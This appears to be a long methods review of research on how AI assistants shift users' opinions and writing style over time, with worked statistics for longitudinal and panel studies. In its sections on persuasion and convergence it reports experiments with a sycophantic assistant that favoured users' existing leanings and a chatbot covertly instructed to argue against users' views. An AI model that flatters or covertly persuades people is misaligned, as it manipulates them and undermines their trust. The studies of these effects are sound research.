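Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but saved only about 7.5% of their time. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds, compared with the 72 seconds expected if they had paused only as often as people writing alone. They probably spent the extra time reading and judging the suggestions. Topics common in the suggestions were also common in the posts, even in the parts people typed themselves.

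This explains well how an assistant sets the topic, but not as well why opinions shift, especially among people who accept none of its suggestions. Someone who spends five minutes arguing against a suggestion might be expected to end up more opposed to it. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they wrote, they may infer their opinion from what they wrote, or they may recall the AI's arguments more easily during the survey. If ease of recall is the cause, the effect should fade as people forget the arguments, whereas an opinion they have adopted as their own could last longer. Neither set of experiments followed people after the session, so neither can distinguish these explanations.

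### How long a change lasts

Research on AI persuasion rarely includes follow-ups. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all experiments measured opinions straight after the conversation. Most of the exceptions tested chatbots that openly argue a case, not autocomplete.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that conversations with AI immediately shifted people's agreement with UK policy positions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for elite human debaters.

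In the first study of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o to persuade people to adopt a given position on a political issue. When they contacted participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained.

In a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original effect.

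The two studies used different models and topics, so their figures cannot be combined to show how quickly the effect fades. But in both studies the effect shrank without disappearing. The opinion change from one conversation can plausibly last for weeks, though more than half of it may be gone within a month.

Repeated conversations with an assistant could sustain a shift in someone's opinion even if the effect of each one fades. Suppose that a person has one conversation a month on a topic, that each moves them by 10 points, and that 40% of any accumulated shift remains a month later. Just after each conversation, the total shift would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and it would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. This estimate is probably high, because it assumes that the fifth conversation persuades as well as the first.

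*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether a chatbot can bring people on opposite sides of an issue closer together, and followed up with them after a month. The experiment included 811 Americans who wanted either more or less support for Ukraine than the current level. In a six-minute conversation, GPT-4o tried to persuade half of them to prefer the current level. In the control group, it tried to make people feel validated in their existing view.

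On a seven-point scale, the gap between liberals and conservatives fell from 1.86 to 1.58 with the persuasive chatbot, and went from 1.80 to 1.84 in the control group, which used a validating chatbot. People who used the persuasive chatbot also moved closer to the middle option, and this effect was still significant a month later, in a follow-up that disguised its connection to the original study. The control group hardly moved, so the difference didn't arise because the validating chatbot made people more extreme. A chatbot can therefore make views converge for at least a month when instructed to. In Walter's second experiment, on immigration, people who only read the same arguments moved to the centre at least as much as people who discussed them with the AI.

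*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment with 1,968 people in which conversations with GPT-4 made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days. There was no sign that conversations meant to make them more confident did so. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an effect on moral judgements that was slightly larger after two weeks than immediately afterwards, but that result comes from about 50 people and only just reached significance after the researchers removed two outliers.

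### Correct answers and lasting skill

An assistant may also change beliefs by correcting them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone.

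Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help, but the improvement did not persist without it. At the start of the last session, before any help, they were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7). Accuracy on the new items after the chat fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4, almost entirely because participants missed more of the fakes.

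The results are good evidence that participants made no large, lasting improvement at spotting fake news, but weaker evidence that the chatbot made them worse at it. No group judged the news for a month without AI, so boredom or a harder set of items could also explain the decline. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10. The researchers showed participants some items from the previous session but left these out of the analysis, so the results don't show whether people kept their corrected beliefs.

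Participants' agreement with the chatbot, measured by phrases such as "you're right", rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over the month, although the paper's results section gives the first figure as 20.9%. Rani and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overreliance. But before the study, they removed every item that the chatbot misjudged, so agreeing with it more often was a sensible response to experience. A study would have to include some wrong answers from the chatbot to distinguish overreliance from justified trust.

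The best evidence against the fear that chatbots misinform people comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 UK residents to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and others used a search engine. Everyone rated true and false statements on all four topics before and after their research, so the topics they had not researched served as a comparison.

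People who used a chatbot and people who used search both came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. In the statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search added only 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). A second experiment with 1,711 people found that instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or flattering made no detectable difference either. The persuasion studies found large effects, and the results probably differ because people in these experiments were looking up facts, which gives a chatbot less opportunity to argue for a position.

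After doing research, people did agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore change little, but a chatbot may change both the knowledge and the opinions of someone who would not otherwise have looked the topic up. Luettgau and colleagues tested only short sessions, on four topics in one country, with none of the models known for a strong political slant.

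### Whether a population's views converge

Evidence that an assistant shifts opinions doesn't show that it makes them more alike. In the 2023 autocomplete experiment, the two models pushed their users in opposite directions. If half a country used each model, the country's opinions about social media would spread out. An assistant makes opinions converge only if it moves people on different sides towards each other.

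In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that an ordinary assistant can shift users' opinions in one session. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI and others did not, and everyone made a final choice.

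The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller with the AI than without it. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart. A more sycophantic version weakened the convergence but did not reverse it.

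People seem to have used the information in the AI's replies despite the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, the AI made them more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, and some of the convergence may just be people finding that answer. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between these tasks and matters of preference. Their main result compares two groups' averages, so it doesn't show how much people within each group still differed. It also concerns choices people made minutes after the conversation.

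Convergence may be weaker on party politics. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared conversations with six LLMs to deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue at length with one another. Among its 4,088 American participants, about 44% of those who discussed political issues or AI policy with an LLM said it had changed their views. The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI conversations did.

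The main experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to everyday use over a long period. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The others kept the normal version, and some had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

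Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion was growing.

This is partly because the subject seldom arose. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. But rarity is not the whole explanation. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the lowest third, yet their opinions shifted no more. Passing remarks may persuade less than a sustained argument, or their effect may wear off sooner. The effect was 0.099 among people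 whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with one in the week before. People who happened to discuss the economy just before the survey may differ from the rest, so this is only weak evidence that the effect fades quickly.

The experiment is good evidence that occasional slanted remarks in everyday use have little effect on a particular opinion, but it does not test whether ordinary assistants make a population's views converge. Everyone in it used a chatbot, so any shift that the normal version caused would have occurred in all the groups and cancelled out when they were compared. The researchers also measured opinions on only one policy, chosen in advance, while a general assistant might nudge its users on hundreds of subjects that nobody thought to measure.

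As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared how much opinions vary among people who use an ordinary assistant for months with how much they vary among similar people who do not. Platform data on the diversity of users' messages cover long periods, but they record what people type, not what they believe. Longer trials of flattering assistants have randomly assigned participants to groups, but have mostly measured their relationships and feelings. Ordinary use could plausibly make people's views more alike, and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives some reason to expect this, but nobody has shown that it happens outside a single session.

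## Choosing measures of style and belief

The basic rule for comparing long-term users of an assistant with similar non-users is to measure drift in style and belief on tasks that participants do without AI help.

### Setting an unaided task

An unaided writing task can be as simple as 250 words on whether a town should ban cars from its centre. People need a new prompt each time, because they may remember what they wrote if they get the same one in January and December. But prompts differ, and the effect of a new prompt can be mistaken for a change in the writer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, changing the object shifted the control group's average similarity by up to 0.18, three times the gap between the groups on day 30.

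The solution is to rotate prompts across people. With three prompts and three dates, researchers divide the users at random into thirds, and do the same with the non-users:

| | January | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
| Second third | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt A |
| Last third | Prompt C | Prompt A | Prompt B |

Everyone answers each prompt once, and every date has the same mix of prompts. If prompt C leads people to write longer sentences, it raises average sentence length equally on all three dates, so it cannot create a false change.

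Rotating prompts among participants leaves fewer pairs of texts for measuring homogenization. Texts on the same question are more alike than texts on different questions, so researchers should compare only texts that answer the same prompt. Thirty people who all answer one prompt produce 435 pairs of texts, but three groups of ten, each answering a different prompt, produce only 135 (3 × 45).

Participants should be able to write about the topic from memory. *Conceptualizing “Noaiphobia”*, a pilot study of stress in 18 sports science students writing with and without AI, first surveyed 245 students and chose the topic most of them felt confident about. The texts also have to be long enough to analyse. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), for example, left out stories of fewer than 150 words.

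In Yakura and colleagues' picture game, people were still using a chatbot's words three minutes after it was gone, so a writing task straight after a session may pick up a short-lived effect. Scheduling the task before the day's first use of an assistant is better.

Preventing people from using an assistant is easy if they are all in one room. In the stress study, students wrote on paper with their phones switched off. Online, researchers can have people type into a page that turns off autocomplete and records when they paste text or switch tabs. *Perceptions vs. practices*, a study of how learners of English use ChatGPT, collected such records with a browser extension and a screen recorder. Researchers who supply the assistant can also check its logs. *Borrowed or kept?*, an experiment on unaided reasoning after AI help, kept the full text of every prompt and response.

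None of these checks catches someone who copies an answer from a phone by hand, so researchers should also ask participants whether they had help, and promise full pay whatever they answer. Hidden help is especially harmful in a study of drift because regular users are more likely to use an assistant during the task, and the text they copy would look just like carryover.

Software that detects AI writing is a poor way to screen texts in these studies because it is most likely to flag people whose own style has drifted towards an assistant's. Removing the flagged texts may therefore remove the effect being studied.

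### Measuring style

*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) measures diversity in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. A longitudinal study should cover all three, because one can change without the others.

A rise in the words that an assistant favours is the most direct sign of its influence on vocabulary. Researchers can find these words with Yakura and colleagues' method:

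1. Collect human texts from before ChatGPT's release, of the same type that participants will write.
2. Have the assistant polish each one.
3. For each word $w$, calculate the share of human texts that contain it, $p_{w,\text{human}}$, and the share of polished texts that contain it, $p_{w,\text{AI}}$. Add one to the number of texts with the word and to the total, so that a word missing from one set does not break the next step.
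4. Calculate the word's log-odds score:

$$\text{score}_w = \ln\frac{p_{w,\text{AI}}}{1-p_{w,\text{AI}}} - \ln\frac{p_{w,\text{human}}}{1-p_{w,\text{human}}}$$

Suppose "crucial" appears in 9 of 999 human texts and 99 of the 999 polished ones. The shares are 10/1,000 = 0.01 and 100/1,000 = 0.10, and the score is −2.2 − (−4.6) = 2.4. The odds of finding "crucial" in a text are therefore 11 times as high after polishing. A score of zero would mean the assistant uses the word as often as people do.

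A person's result is the number of high-scoring words per 1,000 words of unaided text. The list should contain at least 100 words, because a 250-word text will often contain none of the words on a short list.

The list must also come from the assistant that participants use. The odds of "delve" appearing in a scientific abstract polished by GPT-3.5 Turbo were about 380 times the human odds, compared with 40 times for GPT-4o and 0.7 times for GPT-5. A researcher who applied a list from 2023 to people who started with GPT-5 could easily miss their drift.

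The software that processes the texts must stay the same as well. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" became more common in YouTube's transcripts from about May 2020, and suspected that YouTube had changed its transcription software, so they transcribed all their podcasts with a single model. Researchers should likewise store participants' original texts and score them all together at the end.

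Van Nuenen used 13 markers to measure sentences and vocabulary in general, including the average length of sentences and words, the share of function words such as "the" and "of", and the frequency of contractions, first-person pronouns, commas and dashes. Variety of vocabulary is harder to measure, because writers repeat words and so the ratio of different words to total words falls as a text gets longer. A measure called MTLD largely avoids this problem by averaging how many words it takes for this ratio to drop below a fixed level.

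When van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, all three models shifted each style marker in the same direction. Contractions, function words and first-person pronouns became rarer, while words became longer and vocabulary more varied. Researchers can therefore state in advance which way they expect people's writing to drift. They should also choose three or four markers in advance, because testing 13 unrelated markers at the usual 5% level would give a 49% chance (1 − 0.95¹³) of at least one false positive.

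To compare meaning, researchers use embeddings, the lists of numbers that similarity software makes from texts. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $A$ and $B$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert \, \lVert B\rVert}$$

The top is the sum of the products of matching numbers. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that three people's texts have the embeddings A = (4, 3), B = (3, 4) and C = (0, 5), which all have length 5:

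- A and B: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96
- A and C: (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / 25 = 0.60
- B and C: (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) / 25 = 0.80

The average similarity in this group is 0.79. Whether that is high depends on the software and the task. Random pairs of van Nuenen's stories averaged 0.22, while pairs of Contractor and Reyes's essays averaged 0.72 even when the two essays answered different questions. Researchers should compare only scores from the same software and prompt.

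Ordinary embeddings mostly capture content. Van Nuenen's rewritten stories scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for similarity to the originals, although their style had changed greatly. Other embedding models capture style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) used one to test whether people who edited AI drafts made them sound more like their own unassisted writing.

Researchers should also check that the scores match what readers notice. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), people rated the similarity of five pairs of news texts whose cosine similarities ranged from 0.38 to 0.88. Five pairs are too few to generalise from, but researchers could run the same check on fifty pairs of their own texts.

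### Why 465 pairs are not 465 observations

The 31 students in Liu and colleagues' ChatGPT group form 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs. Each student is in 30 of them, so a test that treats the pairs as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the similarity between the texts of persons $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \mu + u_i + u_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is higher for people who write typical texts, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that pair. If $u$ has standard deviation $\sigma_u$ and $e$ has standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the average over all pairs of $n$ people has the variance

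$$\frac{4\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}$$

The first term depends on the number of people and usually dominates. With $\sigma_u = 0.05$, $\sigma_e = 0.10$ and 31 people, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the average) is 0.019. Treating the pairs as independent would give 0.006. If two such groups differed by 0.03, a test that assumed independence would give a p-value of about 0.0002 instead of the correct value of about 0.25, which is hardly any evidence of a difference.

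Researchers in other fields have met the same problem. *Dyadic Regression* (2019) explains that pairs that share a member vary together, and that ignoring this leads to too many false positives. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) reanalysed studies of pairs published in one journal over six years. The published standard errors were about half what they should have been, though two-thirds of the significant results remained significant after correction.

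The error is not always so large. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) sets out a standard correction and applies it to a speed-dating experiment. The correction made little difference once the analysis allowed for repeated choices by the same woman, because each woman met only 5 to 22 men. Studies of similarity usually compare everyone in a group with everyone else, so their error is not limited in this way.

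The remedy is to shuffle or resample people and never pairs. In a randomised study, a permutation test works like this:

1. Calculate the difference in average similarity between the assistant group and the control group.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the people, keeping all of a person's texts together.
3. Form the pairs again within the shuffled groups, and recalculate the difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

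Jo and Raghavan used another method, the jackknife, which also provides a standard error. They left out one participant at a time, with all of that person's pairs, and recalculated the group's average. If $\theta_{(i)}$ is the average without person $i$, and $\bar\theta$ is the mean of these averages, then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\theta_{(i)} - \bar\theta\right)^2}$$

In the three-text example, leaving out A, B and C in turn gives values of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.96, which yield a standard error of 0.21. Three texts are too few for a real study, but even here, treating the three pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.10, about half what it should be.

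### Toward the assistant or toward one another

Movement toward the assistant and homogenization can occur separately, so each needs its own measure.

Inoshita and colleagues measured convergence between writers with a homogenization index, the share of the original variance that disappears. In a long study, this becomes

$$HI = 1 - \frac{\text{variance in December}}{\text{variance in January}}$$

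The simplest measure of movement toward the assistant is the share of the distance that the group's average has covered:

$$T = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{December}} - \bar{y}_{\text{January}}}{\bar{y}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{y}_{\text{January}}}$$

Here $\bar{y}_{\text{AI}}$ is the average for texts the assistant writes by itself on the same prompts. In the earlier example, the five colleagues' sentences averaged 20 words in January, and we can suppose that the assistant's average is 26.

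| December outcome | Average | Movement toward the assistant, $T$ | Homogenization, $HI$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shifts | 23 | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone converges | 20 | 0% | 89% |

Researchers should calculate both figures for the control group as well.

When style has several dimensions, Inoshita and colleagues use a replacement ratio. They divide the distance between the human texts and the assisted texts by the sum of that distance and the distance between the assisted texts and the AI's own. The ratio is 0 when the assisted texts match the human texts in style and 1 when they match the AI's. The essays that GPT-5 mini rewrote scored between 0.70 and 0.76.

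The ratio can rise even when people move no closer to the assistant. Suppose the assistant is 10 units from the group's starting point, and the group moves 5 units at right angles to that direction. The group is now 11.2 units from the assistant, farther than before, but the ratio has risen from 0 to 5 / (5 + 11.2) = 0.31. Random noise can raise it in the same way. A safer measure for a long study is the similarity between each person's unaided text and the assistant's text on the same prompt, recorded at every date. If it rises more among users than in the control group, the users have moved toward the assistant.

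### Measuring beliefs

On each issue, researchers should have people rate several statements from 1 to 7 and average the ratings. For fracking, these might include "Fracking should be banned" and "The benefits of fracking outweigh the damage". Half the statements should favour each side, so that someone who agrees with everything ends up in the middle. The statements should also be moderate, because a person who starts at 7 cannot go any higher.

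Each issue needs a question about certainty as well as one about position, because people can keep the same position while becoming less sure of it. This happened in conversations with GPT-4 that lowered people's confidence in their political views.

People's attitudes can also change without affecting what they plan to do or which policies they support. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), a summary at the top of a page of search results shifted people's attitudes more than a summary in the middle did, but position made no such difference to their intentions or their support for policies.

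The questionnaire should include some issues that the assistant never discussed. Dolan describes how Williams-Ceci and colleagues mixed unrelated topics into their survey so that participants would not guess its purpose. In a long study, these topics can also provide a comparison. If users become more favourable towards everything, including these topics, they have probably changed how they answer surveys. If they change their views only on the subjects they discussed with the assistant, the assistant is a more likely cause.

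This comparison has two weaknesses. People choose what to discuss, and they may already have been changing their minds about those subjects. A change on one issue can also spread to related ones, so someone who turns against fracking may come to favor wind power without discussing it. Comparison issues should therefore be as unrelated as possible to anything participants are likely to ask about.

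A behavioural task shows whether a shift in opinion affects choices. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who had talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model gave opinions on little-known political topics and divided a budget among spending areas on which liberals and conservatives have different priorities. Someone can rate both schools and the police highly, but when the budget is fixed, giving more to one leaves less for the other. Researchers can also make the choice involve real money by letting people give part of a bonus to one of two opposing charities.

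### Reliability and stable meaning

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between two scores from the same people over a period too short for much real change, such as two weeks. A reliability of 0.8 means that about 80% of the variance comes from stable differences between people and 20% from noise. Measuring someone twice brings in the noise twice. If scores have standard deviation $SD$ and reliability $r$, noise alone gives within-person changes a standard deviation of

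$$SD\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference between two scores from the same person is 6.3 points when the reliability is 0.8 and 10 points when it is 0.5. Even with the more reliable measure, one person's score can easily change by 10 points when the person hasn't really changed.

Noise also makes homogenization look smaller than it is. If 40% of the variance in people's scores is noise, that variance can fall by at most 60%, even if everyone's true views become identical.

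Using more statements helps. If each statement has a reliability of $r$ and their errors are unrelated, the average of $k$ statements has a reliability of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Four statements with a reliability of 0.5 each therefore reach 0.8 together. The same reasoning favours two short pieces of writing over one.

Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5 score every essay three times and found that its scores varied little. This shows that GPT-5 scores the same essay consistently, but not that the student would write a similar essay a week later.

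Even a reliable question must keep the same meaning each time people answer it, a requirement researchers call measurement invariance. The simplest way to violate this requirement is to change the wording. Before their trial, Akbulut and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would be asking an AI chatbot for advice, with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. Afterwards, they asked about the chatbot that people had used for the past five days. Comparisons between groups are still fair because every group had the same two versions. But a rise from before to after might only mean that people preferred this chatbot to the ones they had first imagined.

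Respondents may also come to understand the same question differently. Someone might oppose "a universal basic income" in January because they think it means higher unemployment benefits, then learn from an assistant that it goes to everyone. If they support it in December, their answer has changed partly because they are now judging a different policy.

With several statements per issue, researchers can look for this statistically. They model person $i$'s answer to statement $j$ as

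$$y_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j \eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the person's underlying opinion, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the statement reflects it, $\tau_j$ is the statement's starting level, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Comparing averages between dates requires $\lambda_j$ and $\tau_j$ to stay the same for each statement. If agreement with one statement jumps by a full point while the other three hardly move, people may have begun to read that statement differently. The model cannot detect a change that affects all the statements equally, so researchers should also ask a few dozen participants at each date to explain the questions in their own words.

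### What people report and what they do

People's own reports of whether an assistant has changed them are a poor guide, although they would be much cheaper to collect. Dolan reports that most of the people whose opinions had moved towards the biased autocomplete's position denied that it had influenced their thinking. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment, very few of the people who copied a chatbot's words had noticed anything about its vocabulary. Researchers therefore have to ask people for their current opinions at each date and calculate the change themselves.

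What people report about their behaviour can also differ from what they do. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, some participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, while the control group's chatbot did not. Each day, participants rated how "intimate or deep" the conversation had been, and these ratings rose at about the same rate in both groups.

The researchers also had a Gemini model count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in people's messages. The count rose by 0.16 per session in the control group and by 0.25 in the group whose chatbot had a memory. People may therefore have told that chatbot more about themselves without finding the conversations any more intimate.

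The evidence for this is moderate. The analysis of the counts was exploratory, and the difference between the groups' overall averages (3.34 and 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance. The two measures also capture different things, since someone can mention many small facts in a shallow conversation. The researchers checked the model's counts against those of two people on 65 passages. The model differed from the two people about as much as they differed from each other, or slightly more, but the passages came from other collections of text. Researchers who rely on automatic counts should check them on their own participants' messages.

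### A battery that takes 25 minutes

The following set of tasks covers the main outcomes and is short enough to repeat every month or two.

| Task | Minutes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Write about 250 words on a rotating prompt | 12 | Favoured words, sentence length, variety of vocabulary, similarity to other people and to the assistant |
| Write a 100-word message, such as an email to a neighbour | 5 | The same features in everyday writing |
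| Rate four statements and one's certainty on each of four issues, two of them unlikely to come up with the assistant | 4 | Position and certainty |
| Divide a budget among six public services | 2 | Political priorities in a choice with trade-offs |
| Report recent use of assistants and any help with these tasks | 2 | Exposure, and whether the tasks were really unaided |

The times are estimates to test in a pilot. Those for the writing tasks are based on about 20 words a minute, roughly the pace of the students in the stress study, who had five minutes for ten lines. The time for the 20 ratings is based on 12 seconds each. Akbulut and colleagues' sessions lasted 26 minutes on average, and about 90% of the people who completed the first session completed all five.

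The writing should come first, because questions about fracking or policing may give people ideas for what to write. Everyone should complete the battery twice, two weeks apart, before the researchers assign anyone an assistant. Two sessions show how reliable each measure is and give a steadier baseline than one. The researchers should name one main outcome for style and one for belief before looking at any later data. If 25 minutes is too long, they can use only the 250-word piece and the ratings, which together take 16 minutes and cover both style and belief.

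## Panel studies: following people or accounts over months

In a panel study, researchers can repeat a battery like this one every few months. They can also build a panel from chat logs that users donate, or from a platform's own records.

The simplest survey panel has two waves, or dates of measurement. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) compared the attitudes of staff at a state transport department before they received the Copilot assistant and eight weeks later. By then they had all been trained, and the second questionnaire asked about their experiences rather than their expectations, so a change in their answers could have several causes.

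Some panels have run longer. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over 12 months. *From "usefulness" to "dependence"* (Zhang, 2026) followed 524 Chinese university students through four waves over 18 months. Few experiments last that long, and the researchers in these studies did not tell participants how to use a chatbot.

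Surveys depend on people remembering how much they used an assistant. Donated logs avoid this problem because participants download and share their chat history, which often includes months from before the study began. But only some people are willing to share it, and a log usually covers only one of the assistants they use. Platform records cover far more people but contain little information about each person. The best panel for detecting slow changes in beliefs and writing would use logs to measure assistant use, and tasks completed without an assistant to measure the changes.

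A study can have several waves and still not measure change. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* had three waves, two weeks apart, but measured how people used AI in the first, their motivation in the second, and their independent abilities in the third. Since nobody answered the same questions twice, the study cannot show whether anyone's abilities rose or fell.

### Comparing people with themselves

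The basic analysis of a panel is a fixed-effects model, which gives every person their own starting level:

$$y_{it} = a_i + b_t + \beta x_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

This is the earlier model of a person's score, with the effect of exposure simplified to a straight line. Here $x_{it}$ is person $i$'s use of the assistant at date $t$, and $\beta$ is the change in score that goes with one more unit of use. With two waves, fitting the model means comparing changes in use with changes in score. With more waves, researchers subtract each person's average from their figures and allow for the shared trend in the same way.

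The table shows four invented people. Their scores are the number of AI-favoured words per 1,000 words of unaided writing.

| | Hours a week, January | Hours a week, December | Score, January | Score, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| D | 8 | 12 | 14 | 17 |

In the December figures alone, each extra hour of use goes with one more favoured word. A and C used the assistant as much as before, and their scores rose by 1, which estimates the shared trend. B and D added four hours, and their scores rose by 3. The estimate from these changes is therefore (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 words per hour, half the December figure. The other half arises because people who already wrote like an assistant also used the assistant more.

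Fixed effects remove only differences that stay the same. *A Unified Framework of Longitudinal Models* separates omitted variables that are constant over time from those that change, and the second kind can still bias the estimates. If B and D both moved to jobs with more formal writing, the new job could explain both the extra hours and the extra words.

Random error in reported use also shrinks the estimated effect more when a panel study compares changes than when a single survey compares people. Suppose that 80% of the variance in reported hours reflects real differences in use, and that reports from the two dates have a correlation of 0.6. Misreporting would then shrink the single-survey estimate by a fifth and the estimate from changes by half, because (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. A panel that relies on people's recollections can therefore easily miss a real effect.

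The researcher must also decide what counts as exposure. C used the assistant for six hours a week all year, but the calculation above treats C as unexposed because C's hours did not change. That makes sense if the effect depends on current use. If the effect accumulates, $x_{it}$ should be the total hours so far, which for C has grown by about 300 since January. Using current hours in that case would put people who are drifting in the comparison group.

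The same method works with accounts. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compared the political slant of the same authors' posts before and after ChatGPT's release. As a check, the researchers repeated the comparison with a false release date of May 2022, six months before the real one. They still found statistically significant changes in all four groups of authors, and ChatGPT can't have caused any of them. The check covered about seven million observations, enough to make almost any shift in political discussion statistically significant.

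### Whether use predicts later change

Zyphur, Voelkle and colleagues (2020), in *From Data to Causes II*, call fixed-effects models "static" because they relate things measured at the same time. If use and style rise together, a static model cannot show which rose first. Cross-lagged models address this by using each variable to predict the other at the next wave:

$$y_{it} = \mu_t + \alpha\, y_{i,t-1} + \beta\, x_{i,t-1} + e_{it}$$

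$$x_{it} = \nu_t + \delta\, x_{i,t-1} + \gamma\, y_{i,t-1} + u_{it}$$

$\mu_t$ and $\nu_t$ are averages for each date, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ measure how much each variable persists. The terms of interest are $\beta$, which relates earlier use to later style, and $\gamma$, which relates earlier style to later use.

The model has a serious flaw. Suppose Ines uses an assistant heavily and normally scores 12, while Tom never uses one and normally scores 8. By chance, both score 10 in January, and by December both are back to their normal scores. A researcher using the model sees that they started with the same score, and that Ines then gained 2 points while Tom lost 2. The assistant appears to have made a difference of 4 points, although neither person's normal score has changed.

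This happens because, as *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, a panel study of loneliness and conspiracy beliefs, explains, the older model assumes that everyone fluctuates around the same average. The error can be large. Suppose that neither use nor style affects the other, that 40% of the variance in each is stable, and that the stable parts have a correlation of 0.5. Use and style then have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, both within a wave and between waves. With both variables in standard deviations, the model gives

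$$\beta = \frac{0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.2^2} = 0.125$$

This would be about four standard errors from zero in a panel of 1,000 people. By symmetry, $\gamma$ would also be 0.125, and the researcher might report that use changes style and style in turn encourages use.

The assumed figures are realistic. In the three-wave study *The dynamic relationships among AI-assisted formative assessment in music teaching, feedback literacy*, 38% to 47% of the variance in students' scores was stable, and the stable parts correlated at 0.43 to 0.62.

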